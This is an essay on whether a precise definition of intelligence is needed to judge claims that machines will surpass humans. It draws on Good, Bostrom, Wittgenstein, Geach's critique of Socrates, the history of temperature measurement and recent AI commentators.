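# Whether a precise definition of intelligence is needed to judge claims that machines will surpass humans

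## The claim, the objection and what a definition is

Superintelligence usually means a machine intellect far more capable than any human mind. A common objection to predictions of superintelligence is that nobody can judge them until someone defines intelligence. This objection raises the general question of how exact a word's meaning must be before people can use it to say something true.

Two wordings of the claim have become standard. The older is from the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good used this definition to argue that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon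 be far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion", a term that now covers any process in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next one easier or faster.

The other wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". This is slightly weaker than Good's version, since it allows humans to stay ahead in a few domains, and it leaves open which domains are of interest. Both definitions compare performance without explaining what intelligence is, and neither specifies how much "far" or "greatly" means. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks, in a lecture critical of the book's alarm, noted that Bostrom concedes the vagueness of a similar preliminary definition (Wilks 2019).

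Writers usually place "human-level" AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), between today's machines and superintelligence. Definitions of AGI differ, but most describe AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026) calls this picture the linear model, in which every mind falls somewhere on a single line with narrow AI at the bottom, human-level AI in the middle and superintelligence at the top.

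### The objection

From 2011 to 2013 Alexander Kruel emailed researchers questions about AI risk and published their answers on the community blog LessWrong, according to Gyrodiot's *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (2020). An early version asked for the years by which there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of "roughly human-level machine intelligence". Several people declined to give any. *What is Intelligence?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, quotes three of them. Pat Hayes, a past president of the AI society AAAI, did not consider the question answerable because he did not accept human-level intelligence as a meaningful notion. William Uther did not think the term "human level AGI" was well defined. Alan Bundy thought the concept was not "well formed".

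MIRI reads these replies as a complaint about missing definitions, and an understandable one. The fuller reasons that the three men gave go further than that. Hayes told Kruel that intelligence has too many facets for anyone to calibrate it on a linear scale, as one can with sea level. Uther's answers, in Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, include the complaint that the question treats intelligence as a one-dimensional quantity. Machines already played chess better than the best humans, Uther pointed out, and no robot could clean up a child's messy bedroom. Bundy (2017), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, made the same case at more length. Talk of AI overtaking human intelligence presupposes a scale "rather like IQ", with a place for each species, and Bundy thinks no such scale exists. There is a space of many dimensions, and AI systems sit at points in it where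 no animal has ever been. (Bundy's examples, among them Deep Blue and AlphaGo, were machines for a single task, which the general-purpose language models that followed are not.)

A better definition of "human-level" would not answer Hayes or Bundy. If there is no single scale, a definition that places every mind on one is wrong, however precise it is. The refusals therefore contain two objections that are easy to confuse. The first is that the word lacks a definition, which somebody could in principle supply, and the second is that the word does not refer to any one thing.

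People now have the same doubts about the term "AGI". Milan, in *AGI considered harmful*, gave up on it because AI is already superhuman at many things and still far below humans at others. Milan also found it odd that people say AGI is badly specified and then go straight on to discuss when it will arrive. They may be careless, or they may understand the loose term well enough for their discussion, in which case the complaint proves less than it seems to.

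### Kinds of definition

"Define your terms" can be a request for several different things. The most demanding is a precise definition, which states conditions that settle, for any case, whether a word applies. Philosophers usually want these to be necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if everything the word applies to meets it, and sufficient if meeting it is enough for the word to apply. "Leap year" has such a definition. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year ending in 00 must also be divisible by 400. So 1900 was not a leap year, but 2000 was. Very few everyday words have a definition this precise.

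A working definition is a rough statement of meaning that is usable now and open to revision. "A weed is a plant growing where the gardener doesn't want it" is enough for a helper to start weeding, and the gardener can decide about the poppies later. Bostrom, writing for the online magazine Edge, used "intelligence" in a similarly rough way to mean "the panoply of cognitive capacities", including creativity, social intuition and wisdom. MIRI's working definition is more structured. It starts with an agent's ability to achieve its goals in a wide range of environments. But if two agents do equally well and one uses far more resources, the other seems more intelligent, so MIRI divides the ability by the resources used. MIRI acknowledges that the result is still imprecise, since nobody has specified which goals and environments count, or how much.

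An operational definition of a word gives the test or measurement people use to apply it. A school that sends home any child whose thermometer reads 38 °C or more has an operational definition of fever. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson did the equivalent with Kruel's question. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, he first objected, much as Uther had, that human intelligence has many components and the question should be split up among them. He still gave an estimate, but for when AI will be able to do around 80 percent of human jobs at least as well as people do: a 10 percent chance by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2100.

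Readers in the comments liked the approach but soon found problems with it. They asked whether holding a door open counts as a job, and whether a job that one person in the world does, such as flossing horses' teeth, counts as much as one that millions do. They also pointed out that the mix of jobs will change as machines take some of them over. The test had made the question answerable, but someone still had to decide what to include in it.

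A stipulative definition states how a speaker will use a word, whatever other people mean by it. For example, a railway's fare table might define a child as someone aged 5 to 15. Such a definition can be unhelpful or misleading, but it can't be refuted, because it makes no claim about what childhood is. Good's definition is also stipulative, and since "ultraintelligent" was not a common word, it didn't conflict with an established meaning. It does rely on the term "intellectual activities", which Good left with its ordinary meaning. A definition can also belong to several of these kinds. The railway's is stipulative, and it becomes operational once the conductor checks a passenger's age by asking for a birth certificate.

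### Vague, ambiguous and multidimensional words

Words can be imprecise in different ways, and each calls for a different remedy. A word is vague if it has borderline cases that no further facts would settle. A barber could count every hair on a man's head and still not know whether to call him bald. A word is ambiguous if it has two or more separate meanings, as "bank" does, and the remedy is to say which one is meant. A word is multidimensional if it depends on several separate respects. Health, for example, depends on heart, lungs and joints. A doctor may know the exact state of each in two patients and still be unable to say which patient is healthier, because that takes a weighting, a choice of how much each respect counts. This problem can arise even when none of the components is vague.

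Critics have found all three faults in "human-level intelligence". Uther pointed out an ambiguity when he asked whether a "human level AGI" was a system that would end up as smart as a 20-year-old after twenty years of training, and if so, whether Kruel meant the system before or after the training. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the phrase vague, but they mostly describe multidimensionality. They imagine someone listing all the types of cognitive task, weighting each one, scoring a system on them all and combining the results into a single number. The system might score 3.56 on Model X, but they say there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different figure.

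Chilson and Schwitzgebel also complain that the standard shifts. Mastery of chess once seemed to be one of the highest achievements of human intellect, but it stopped counting for much once machines had it. A shifting standard is ambiguous, like a word whose meaning changes over time. Two people can disagree about whether machines have reached it when one is using the 1970 standard and the other is using the 2000 standard.

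### Four kinds of claim

How much these faults matter depends on what someone is claiming. "Machines will surpass humans" can stand for at least four sorts of statement.

The claim may be that machines will be more intelligent than humans, which is a comparison. Good (1962) made similar comparisons when he imagined a machine with the potential intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a far more expensive machine might match a baby, and a little more money would bring it up to the baby Newton. Most readers will understand that ranking without asking for a definition. We can also compare machines in one stated respect without using the word "intelligence". American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* starts from the premise that no scientific definition of intelligence exists, but still sorts AI machines into levels by whether those on one level can learn functions that those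 on a lower level cannot.

A threshold claim places a machine on one side of a line, as in "AI has reached human level". According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues made such a claim in *Nature*, arguing that some artificial systems are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Their conclusion depends on those standards, so a critic with stricter ones can accept every fact they cite and still disagree.

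Some claims specify how much more intelligent machines will be. Evans, in *Ways to think about AGI*, allows that AGI "might scale to 100x more intelligent than a person". Such a ratio requires a scale on which zero means none of the quantity, as well as an ordering from lower to higher. Otherwise the ratio changes with the choice of units. For example, 40 °C is twice 20 °C in number, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 104 and 68, so the order is unchanged but the ratio is no longer two. "A hundred times as intelligent" therefore has no settled meaning until someone specifies what quantity is being multiplied.

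Finally, there are dated forecasts, which add a deadline to one of the other claims. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The anonymous website Boys Who Cried AI lists this as a failed prediction, and nobody needed a precise definition to see that it failed, because the machines of 2000 were far from ultraintelligent. If they had been better than people at half of all intellectual work and worse at the other half, the verdict would have depended heavily on the wording.

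A word can serve one of these purposes and fail at another. "Tall" is vague as a threshold because there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. But "taller than" is clear, and so is "twice as tall", because height in centimetres starts from a real zero. A forecast that a girl will be taller than her mother by 2030 is easy to check, while a forecast that she will be tall by then may not be. Comparisons of baldness are less clear. A man with no hair is balder than a man with a full head of it, but a receding hairline and a bare crown are hard to rank against each other, and nobody knows what "three times as bald" would mean. So we cannot tell which of the four claims are too vague to judge just from the fact that "intelligent" has no precise definition.

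### What "needed" may mean

Saying that a definition is needed is similarly vague. A definition may be needed to understand a claim, to have evidence for it, to measure what it is about, or to settle a dispute over it. Fever illustrates the differences. Long before thermometers, parents understood the word and had good evidence of a fever when a child's forehead was hot. Measuring a fever took a thermometer with a scale. And if a parent and a school disagree about whether a slightly warm child may stay in class, they also need a rule that sets a temperature limit.

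Separating these changes what MIRI's main example, the self-driving car, shows. People have used the term loosely since the 1930s, and it is unclear whether it covers a car guided by a buried cable, or the Navlab car of 1995, which drove itself for 98.2 percent of a trip across the United States. When MIRI wrote, Google's car had driven more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident but still struggled with snow-covered roads. MIRI concludes that the lack of a precise definition did little to hold back progress. That seems right, because engineers understood the goal and could see themselves getting closer to it. But they also had exact measures, such as accident rates and the share of the time a car could run unassisted, so the case is no evidence that research can do without measurement. And if two people had bet in 1990 on whether self-driving cars would exist by 1995,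 they would have had to argue about whether the Navlab car counted.

Kruel's later interviews are a small test of whether more careful wording helps. He replaced "human-level" with "roughly as good as humans" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. One LessWrong commenter thought the answers improved a lot. In the third set of interviews, two of the three researchers who received this version, Pei Wang and J. Storrs Hall, gave even odds by 2030. Neither was among those who had refused to give dates, so the new wording may not explain why they answered. Wang said that by "roughly as good as humans" he meant a system that processes information on roughly the same principles as people do, without necessarily having the same capabilities. Hall did not say what he took the phrase to mean, so the two may have been predicting different things.

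This debate has three positions on the original objection. The first is that the ordinary concept is enough, because "intelligent" works like "strong" or "healthy", words we can use to make true comparisons although nobody can define them exactly. The second is that a definition must come first, because until someone specifies what would count as surpassing humans, neither side can know what evidence it needs. The third, held by Hayes and Bundy and by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, is that machines and people have many abilities in different proportions, so there is no single thing to surpass.

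## The case that the ordinary concept is enough

The argument that people can use a word well without being able to define it is older than the dispute over AI. Its best-known statement is in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which uses the word "game" as its example. Board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games all count. Wittgenstein told his readers to look and see whether these have something in common, rather than assume that they must. Patience has no competition between players. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis both take skill, but the skills are very different, and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes hardly any.

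Wittgenstein found a network of overlapping similarities rather than a common feature. He called them family resemblances because build, facial features and temperament overlap among relatives in the same way. Similarly, a thread holds together because many fibres overlap, even though no fibre runs its whole length.

If Wittgenstein is right, the word "game" has no precise boundary to discover, because nobody has drawn one. Anyone may draw one for a special purpose, as a licensing officer might when deciding which machines a pub can install, but people could already use the word without it. Wittgenstein pointed out that people could likewise measure a field in paces before anyone fixed a pace at 75 centimetres.

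The logician Gottlob Frege compared a concept to an area, and held that an area with vague boundaries is not an area. Wittgenstein replied with the example of a man in a city square who points and says "Stand roughly there." The man has drawn no boundary, but his companion still knows where to go. Wittgenstein added that an inexact instruction can still be usable. A chalk line around the spot would be more exact, but the line has width, and nobody has said what counts as overstepping it. The exactness worth having depends on the purpose, and a joiner doesn't need to know the width of a table to the nearest thousandth of an inch.

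That dependence on purpose also limits the argument. "Stand roughly there" is precise enough for taking a photograph but useless for lining up sprinters. Wittgenstein imagined someone who says "Show the children a game" and finds the other person teaching them to gamble with dice. The speaker didn't mean that sort of game, though they had never thought of excluding dice. Wittgenstein used the case to show that we can mean something without having every exclusion in mind. But the two people would have agreed about chess and tennis, and they still disagreed about an example that neither had discussed.

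"Game" also differs from "intelligent" in that nobody ranks activities by how much of a game they are, whereas the claim about machines usually compares them with humans. Wittgenstein gives us good reason to think that "intelligent" can have a meaning without a precise definition, but there may still be no definite answer to which of two particular things is more intelligent.

Wittgenstein also saw a problem with defining a concept that people already use. Someone can draw a sharp picture to match a slightly blurred one, but if the colours in the original all merge, a circle matches it as well as a rectangle does, and "Anything—and nothing—is right." He thought that people who look for definitions in aesthetics are in this position. If "intelligence" is that blurred, a definition would be one choice among many rather than a record of what people had meant all along, like the rival weightings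 that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call Model X and Model Y.

The LessWrong essay *Conceptual Engineering* traces this idea from Wittgenstein to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's prototype theory, which holds that people sort things by their resemblance to typical examples. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. If people do sort things this way, that would help explain why they can use "intelligent" fluently but fail to define it.

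### Geach's charge against Socrates

In Plato's early dialogues, Socrates asks people who confidently use moral words what courage or piety is, and none of them can tell him. In 1966 the British philosopher Peter Geach accused Socrates of a fallacy. Wolfsdorf (2020), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, sets out the two propositions that Geach attributed to him. The first is that you can't know you are applying a word correctly unless you can give a general criterion for applying it. The second is that examples are no use for arriving at the word's meaning. Anyone who believes both is stuck, because they need the definition to recognise an example and have no examples from which to find the definition. Geach thought that ordinary life refutes this, since "we know heaps of things without being able to define the terms".

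*Definição em Sócrates e a crítica de Geach* (Borges, 2018) quotes an example of Geach's in which someone remarks that machines are not even alive, still less able to think, and an opponent demands a definition of "alive". Geach called the demand a clear example of the fallacy. He was defending a sceptic about machines, so both sides can use his argument. If Good could say without a definition that machines will be more intelligent than people, a critic can say without a definition that machines don't understand anything.

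Geach thought a discussion needs some agreement to start from. People who broadly agree about what a word applies to can look for a criterion that fits their examples, and people who agree on a criterion can use it to test examples. If they agree on neither, he thought the discussion was bound to fail, because they can't tell whether they mean the same thing by the word.

"Intelligent" easily meets this condition for people and animals, since almost everyone agrees that an adult is more intelligent than a toddler, and a dog more intelligent than a worm. There is less agreement about machines. Two people can agree on every move a computer made to beat a grandmaster, yet disagree about whether the win is a sign of intelligence or just fast arithmetic. They may also disagree about the criterion, if one cares only about results and the other about how the machine gets them. By Geach's own test,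 they should say more about what they mean before they go on.

Some scholars defend Socrates by denying that he held the principle. In the *Laches* he accepts that soldiers who stay in rank and face the enemy are courageous, and asks what they have in common with courageous people elsewhere. Geach thought Socrates ruled out using examples this way. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith, whose reading Wolfsdorf discusses, think Socrates required a definition only for judging cases in general, as an expert does. A person without one could still know some ordinary instances. A definition would matter for a controversial case such as that of Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father over a killing and is sure that this is pious.

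Wolfsdorf thinks Socrates meant the stronger claim. In the *Hippias Major*, Socrates has been praising parts of some speeches as beautiful and condemning others, and someone asks how he can know which are which when he can't say what the beautiful is. Nothing in the text suggests that the speeches were unusual or hard to judge.

Other scholars accept that Socrates held the principle but deny that it is a fallacy. Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, points out that when Socrates asked "What is piety?", he wanted to know what makes pious actions pious, which a dictionary could not tell him. His question was like a scientist's question about what water is, to which the answer is H₂O. He also had what Benson calls "a rather robust conception of knowledge or wisdom". On this conception, someone with contradictory beliefs about courage has no knowledge of it, even if they can point out many brave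 soldiers. Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, argues similarly that Plato's word for knowledge, *episteme*, is closely tied to having an explanation. Without a general account of piety, nobody knows in this sense that an action is pious. People can still use examples to search for an account, but they can't yet know that the examples are genuine.

This is a good defence of Socrates, but it gives little support to the objection to claims about AI. If knowledge requires a full explanation, nobody yet knows that Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler. Someone judging a forecast wants good evidence, which is a lower standard that Socrates himself acted on. Wolfsdorf notes that in the *Crito*, where Socrates refuses to escape from prison, he strongly believes that escaping would be unjust but doesn't claim to know it. He had no definition of justice, but he acted on this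 belief and stayed in prison, where he died.

Benson's comparison with water also helps here. People recognised rain and rivers as water for thousands of years before chemists found out what water is. *Socrates, the 'What is F-ness?' Question, and the Priority of Definition* (2022) says that Socrates' question can begin either a conceptual investigation or a causal one. "What is intelligence?" can likewise be a question about what people mean by the word or about what in a brain or a machine produces the abilities. People can compare two minds before they answer the causal question.

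Brickhouse and Smith's reading is more of a problem for Geach's side. If definitions are for controversial cases, a machine unlike anything people have judged before may need one, even though Einstein and the toddler do not. Borges adds that Geach never argued that the principle is false in general. Geach's other illustration was a philosopher who would not accept that a proper name is a word until someone rigorously defined "word". Borges allows that the everyday sense of "alive" may be enough for a remark about machines. But whether the name "João" is a word is a technical question, so it is reasonable to clarify the term first.

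### Ranking heat before measuring it

Temperature is a useful test of these ideas because it now has an exact scale and once had none. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, asks what people had to settle before they could put a number on temperature. They could already rank things as hotter or colder, and cooks and blacksmiths depended on doing so by touch and by eye.

The earliest instruments, called thermoscopes, showed only that something had become hotter or colder, for instance by the rise and fall of a liquid in a tube. To put numbers on the tube, people needed fixed points, such as the boiling point of water. But checking that water always boils at the same temperature seemed to require a thermometer they already trusted. According to the Diversity Reading List's summary, *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang,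 examines how scientists checked thermometers without this circularity.

Part of Chang's answer is that they began with touch. People had some reason to trust an instrument that rose whenever they moved it from cold water into hot. Once they trusted it, they could use it to correct their sense of touch. Lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in ice water and cold to one that has been in a hot bath, but the instrument gives the same reading in both cases. So a rough, undefined ranking helped people produce the scale, which they then used to improve the ranking.

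Precision did not always help. The explorer Johann Gmelin, who was in Siberia between 1733 and 1743, recorded a temperature of −120 °F. NYU lecture notes on Chang's *Inventing Temperature* quote his confidence that the thermometer was not subject to "the same deception as the senses". But the reading was far too low because the mercury, which freezes at about −38 °F, had frozen. Gmelin also reported birds falling out of the air as if dead. His ordinary judgement that the cold was extreme was right, even though he got the exact figure wrong by using the thermometer outside the range in which it worked. A test of intelligence that works for schoolchildren could mislead people about machines in the same way.

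A ranking also left open how far apart the degrees should be. Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water to find the true midpoint between two temperatures. John Dalton objected in 1808, as the NYU notes record, that this was of little use without knowing whether water's capacity for heat stays constant. If the capacity changes, the mixture isn't at the midpoint. Both men could still accept that the mixture was hotter than the cold water and colder than the hot. They could rank the temperatures but couldn't reliably measure the distances between them. Anyone who says that a machine will be a hundred times as intelligent as a person is in the same position.

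This history offers only limited support for relying on the ordinary concept of intelligence. Temperature turned out to be a single quantity, and any two bodies can be compared by putting them in contact, since heat flows from the hotter to the colder. No such test exists for two minds. Even the everyday idea of heat needed some correction. An iron railing feels colder than the wooden bench next to it when both are at the same temperature. A red-hot needle is hotter than a lukewarm bath, but the bath would melt more ice, so "how much heat" and "how hot" had to become separate questions. The history of temperature shows that people can rank things correctly before they can define what they are ranking, but not that every ranking reflects a single quantity. Hayes and Bundy would say that no single quantity lies behind rankings of intelligence.

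### Strength and the grandmother

The blogger Scott Alexander applies this case to machines most directly in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). The Platonists of the title are people who believe in a perfect essence of intelligence that exists apart from any particular intelligent thing. Alexander argues that predictions about AI require intelligence to exist only in the fuzzy way that all concepts do, not as an essence of this kind.

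1. A concept is a bundle of useful correlations. "Stronger" is shorthand for many smaller claims about lifting weights, boxing, wrestling, biceps and grip.
2. When the smaller claims agree, the shorthand is true. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because Tyson would beat her at all of these things.
3. When the smaller claims conflict, there may be no answer. Perhaps Tyson would win a boxing match with Arnold Schwarzenegger, and Schwarzenegger would lift more.
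4. "More intelligent" works in the same way. Einstein would beat a toddler at arithmetic, riddles and reading, but Einstein was better at physics than Beethoven and worse at composing.
5. Intellectual abilities do tend to go together in people, across animal species and across generations of AI models.
6. Therefore the claim that machines will be more intelligent than humans makes sense and could be true.

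There is no end to the smaller claims, so we could not drop the shorthand and discuss them one by one, as someone might suggest. Alexander, for example, asks whether Tyson could lift an alligator faster than Schwarzenegger while standing on one foot in the Ozark Mountains. People who had to go through every such contest first could never call anyone strong.

Alexander claims only to have shown that a certain idea about AI is coherent, not that it will come true. He also does not expect machines to surpass people at everything. He notes that humans are not smarter than chimpanzees in every way, yet nobody hesitates to call humans smarter. He expects that a large enough AI system with enough training data will be ahead of people in enough ways for the comparison to feel similar.

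Alexander says that if arm strength turned out to be completely uncorrelated with grip strength, and neither had anything to do with winning fights, it would be fair to call "strength" a worthless concept and abandon it. (He also warns against the opposite mistake of insisting that either Tyson or Schwarzenegger must really be the stronger.) So premise 5 is a factual claim that evidence could overturn, and the same evidence would count against using the word "intelligence" for machines at all.

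The condition matters more for some claims than for others. Tyson beats the grandmother at every test on the list, and he would still do so if grip and arm strength were unrelated across the population. But we need the correlation to predict results on tests we haven't seen, as when we watch Tyson lift a heavy barbell and expect him to have a strong grip as well. Forecasts about AI depend on such inferences, since nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist yet.

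The reasons for a correlation therefore matter. Strong arms and strong legs go together because age, testosterone and training affect all the muscles of one body. Alexander lists similar causes for mental abilities in people, such as schooling, nutrition and exposure to lead. Most of these have no counterpart in a computer, so the correlation in people is weak evidence for one in machines. He needs another common cause for machines, and he proposes the size of an artificial neural network, its arrangement and the amount of data it learns from.

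*Conceptual Engineering* gives an example of what happens to a word when a correlation fails. Gardeners care whether soil is clay or sand, and artists who work with earth care whether it is dark or light. Suppose all the clay they have seen is dark and all the sand is light. Both groups could then use the same two names without noticing that they mean different things by them. If somebody then brings in light-coloured clay, the gardeners will call it by one name and the artists by the other, though neither group has ever misused its words.

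Machines could separate abilities that "intelligent" covers and that usually go together in people. Among people, wide knowledge is usually a sign of someone who learns quickly. A machine that has read a large part of the internet might know more than any person and still need far more examples than a child does to learn something new. Two people who agree about every human being they know could then disagree about the machine, because one is judging its knowledge and the other its learning. They should then discuss knowledge and learning separately, as the essay recommends doing with the two meanings of "sound" in the old puzzle of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. The word covers both waves in the air and the experience of hearing them, which normally occur together.

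Alexander also recalls his earlier advice to beware of "isolated demands for rigor", strict standards that people apply only to a claim they doubt. This is a fair complaint against a critic who calls one colleague brighter than another but finds "more intelligent" meaningless. It doesn't apply to Bundy, who rejects a single scale for animals as well as for machines. People make such comparisons all the time, but Bundy is wrong only if the comparisons are true. Alexander's premises 2 and 4 are good reasons to think that the lopsided ones are.

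### Chimpanzees, fire and flight

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a blunter argument in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that over the last thirty years humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees have won none. They attribute the difference to something about human brains that lets us do things chimpanzees can't, rather than to bias in the prize committee. "Intelligence" is their label for that something, though nobody understands it well yet.

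This comparison is as safe as the one between Tyson and the grandmother, because any sensible definition would put humans ahead. But the prizes are a poor guide to what the label refers to. A person born 30,000 years ago would not have won one either, despite having much the same kind of brain, because chemistry also takes writing, schools and laboratories. The "something" may be several things, including a talent for learning from other people, and we can't learn from the chimpanzees' record which of them a machine would need.

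Yudkowsky and Soares also compare intelligence to fire. A forest fire burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry, and humans made fires long before anyone understood combustion. So people can build something that they can't define, and it can kill them. They are right, and this fully answers anyone who thinks that AI must be harmless until somebody defines intelligence. But Hayes, Uther and Bundy complained that they could not judge a prediction. The fire analogy does not address that complaint, because it describes a fire that is already burning.

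Fire is also much easier to recognise than intelligence, because it gives off heat and light and turns wood to ash. Even so, people went wrong when they applied the everyday concept to unfamiliar things. For much of history many people took the sun to be a great fire, though it isn't burning in the chemist's sense. Being able to recognise a burning candle didn't help them classify the sun correctly.

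Yudkowsky and Soares expect some people to protest that an AI is "not truly intelligent" even if it does scientific research thousands of times faster than the best humans. They reply that the effects on the world will be enormous whatever the AI is called. They then explain that they use "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting and steering the world, not any particular process inside the machine. The reply works because they have said what they mean by the word, so they are relying on a working definition as well as the ordinary concept.

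Flight is the most popular of these analogies. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein used it in a talk, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene* (2025), after a listener asked what AGI is. He called the definition an interesting question and "almost an irrelevant" one. In his analogy, people set out to build a flying machine. Their first attempt glides for 100 metres and crashes, and the next year's goes 180. Later ones stay up for nearly a minute, then for five minutes without steering, then for almost an hour under control. People could have argued at length about which machine was the first that could fly, but Sohl-Dickstein said this is now a silly question, and he expects arguments about AGI to go the same way. John Vastola's *What is intelligence?* (2025) retells the analogy with the Wright brothers, who never needed to define flying, though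 Vastola still thinks a working definition of intelligence is worth having.

The analogy holds for thresholds. A vague boundary causes trouble only for things near it, and a machine that keeps improving will not stay near it for long. The analogy also explains how people can see progress while they disagree about the goal.

But anyone with a tape measure and a watch could compare those flights, and anyone could see whether a machine was off the ground. Intelligence has no measure that plain. The nearest equivalents are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and drawing a conclusion about intelligence from a benchmark score requires an argument. A listener asked Sohl-Dickstein whether models might do well on benchmarks that don't correspond to what people care about. He said this was hard to rule out entirely, but that anyone who can't quantify what is missing has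 a high burden of proof. Geach would have found that too strict. If we can see that models are improving without defining intelligence, a doubter can also see that something is missing without quantifying it.

The example of flight also involves a different question from whether machines will surpass humans. Whether a machine can fly is a matter of reaching a threshold, while whether machines have surpassed birds at flying is a comparison, which is harder to judge even today. Aeroplanes go faster and carry more than any bird, but no airliner can land on a twig or collect its own fuel in flight, as a swallow does by catching insects. Most of us would say that aeroplanes have surpassed birds, because we care about speed and cargo, but someone who cared about landing on twigs could disagree without being wrong about the facts.

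Soon after Sohl-Dickstein gave his answer, a listener asked what exactly the respondents thought would happen in a graph of survey forecasts for AGI. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the survey had included a definition, but he couldn't remember its exact wording. Although he could describe progress without a definition, the listener needed one to make sense of the dates.

### Starting with a rough definition

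Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote MIRI's essay on the meaning of intelligence, would agree that precision can wait, though he wants it eventually. He quotes Bertrand Russell's advice that people have to achieve precision as they go along, and the physicist Milan Ćirković's observation that a proper modern definition of number came only in the twentieth century, after the development of axiomatic set theory. People had been counting correctly long before then. Mathematicians also used the square root of −1 for about two hundred years before they worked out what it meant, and they kept using it because it led to correct results.

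His main example, the self-driving car, follows the same pattern. In 1955, a modified Studebaker could brake for obstacles, but somebody had to program each turn in advance. In the 1980s, the VaMoRs vehicles used computer vision to steer around turns, though they weren't ready for public roads. Robotic cars finished a 132-mile off-road course in 2005, and two years later others finished an urban race while obeying traffic laws. People can disagree about which of these was the first self-driving car and still rank them in nearly the same order, because, as with flight, they have plain tests to go by. People can check their answers against sheep or roads before they have a definition, but it is harder to say what they could check against for intelligence in general.

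Muehlhauser accepts that a term is useless if it carries no information, so he adopts Yudkowsky's phrase "efficient cross-domain optimization" as a working definition. The phrase names the measure described earlier, success at achieving goals divided by the resources used. Defining intelligence by performance has the advantage that the same definition can cover an insect, a person and a computer, whether or not the agent is conscious or gets its results by brute calculation. To make the definition more exact, Muehlhauser suggests giving more weight to the goals and environments that concern us. Science would count for more than abstract art, and success in our solar system for more than success inside a black hole.

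A machine that made better discoveries than any living scientist but used as much electricity as a city could surpass humans by Good's and Bostrom's definitions and still rank below them by Muehlhauser's, which divides by the resources used. The result can even depend on which resources we count. Sohl-Dickstein said in his 2025 talk that the leading models used more energy per word than a human brain alone would, but less than a whole person does. If such a model and a human author wrote equally well, the author would be more intelligent if we counted only the brain's energy, and less intelligent if we counted the whole body's. We didn't have to choose between these ways of counting when we were comparing only human writers.

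## The case for defining intelligence first

People who want to define intelligence first think that comparing machines with humans will keep requiring choices such as whether to count the energy used by the brain or by the whole body. Two people can agree about all of a system's answers, mistakes and energy use, and still disagree about whether it is more intelligent than a person. Another experiment would not settle their disagreement, because they would agree about its result too.

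Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, collects some real verdicts on language models. One team tested GPT-4 at length and concluded that it could reasonably be seen as an early version of AGI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that today's models are intelligent and understand language as people do. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks that current systems are not even as smart as a house cat. Nguyen puts the conflict down to the critics and admirers judging different things, such as performance, reasoning and efficiency, and calling them all intelligence. In science, Nguyen argues, a concept settles what researchers have to explain, what counts as evidence and how they measure progress. (Some of this dispute is still about facts. LeCun says that the systems plan badly, and people can test that.)

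Researchers may also mistake the appearance of progress for progress. Chess programs improved for decades, and many people took this as a step towards general intelligence. But as Legg and Hutter (2007) noted in *Universal Intelligence*, if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the program that beat him, would be useless until people reworked it. Legg and Veness (2011) concluded in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that researchers will lack reliable ways to measure progress towards generally intelligent machines until they have a more precise definition of intelligence.

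Someone who accepts this argument wants a definition only for the hard cases, as Socrates does on Brickhouse and Smith's reading, and expects the most important claims about machines to be among those cases. The argument doesn't depend on the principle that Geach attributed to Socrates.

### Replacing a loose concept with an exact one

Chen (2026) says in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that we urgently need a definition that covers both people and AI. Chen complains that many people expect AI to surpass humans, but nobody can clearly say how wide the gap is now. Chen borrows a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar confusion over "probability". The method, which Carnap called explication, replaces a loose everyday concept with an exact one that scientists can use. Because the everyday concept is inexact, Carnap thought it made little sense to ask whether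 the replacement is right or wrong. He thought we could only ask whether it is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than a rival.

He gave four tests for this. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one that people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one, though large differences are allowed. "Fish" once covered almost anything that lived in the sea, including whales and seals, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that leaves them out. The new concept should also be exact, with clear rules for its use, and fruitful, meaning that scientists can use it to state many general laws. A zoologist who learns that an animal is a fish in the narrower sense can expect it to have gills, but can infer very little from learning only that it lives in the sea. Finally, the new concept should be as simple as the other three tests allow.

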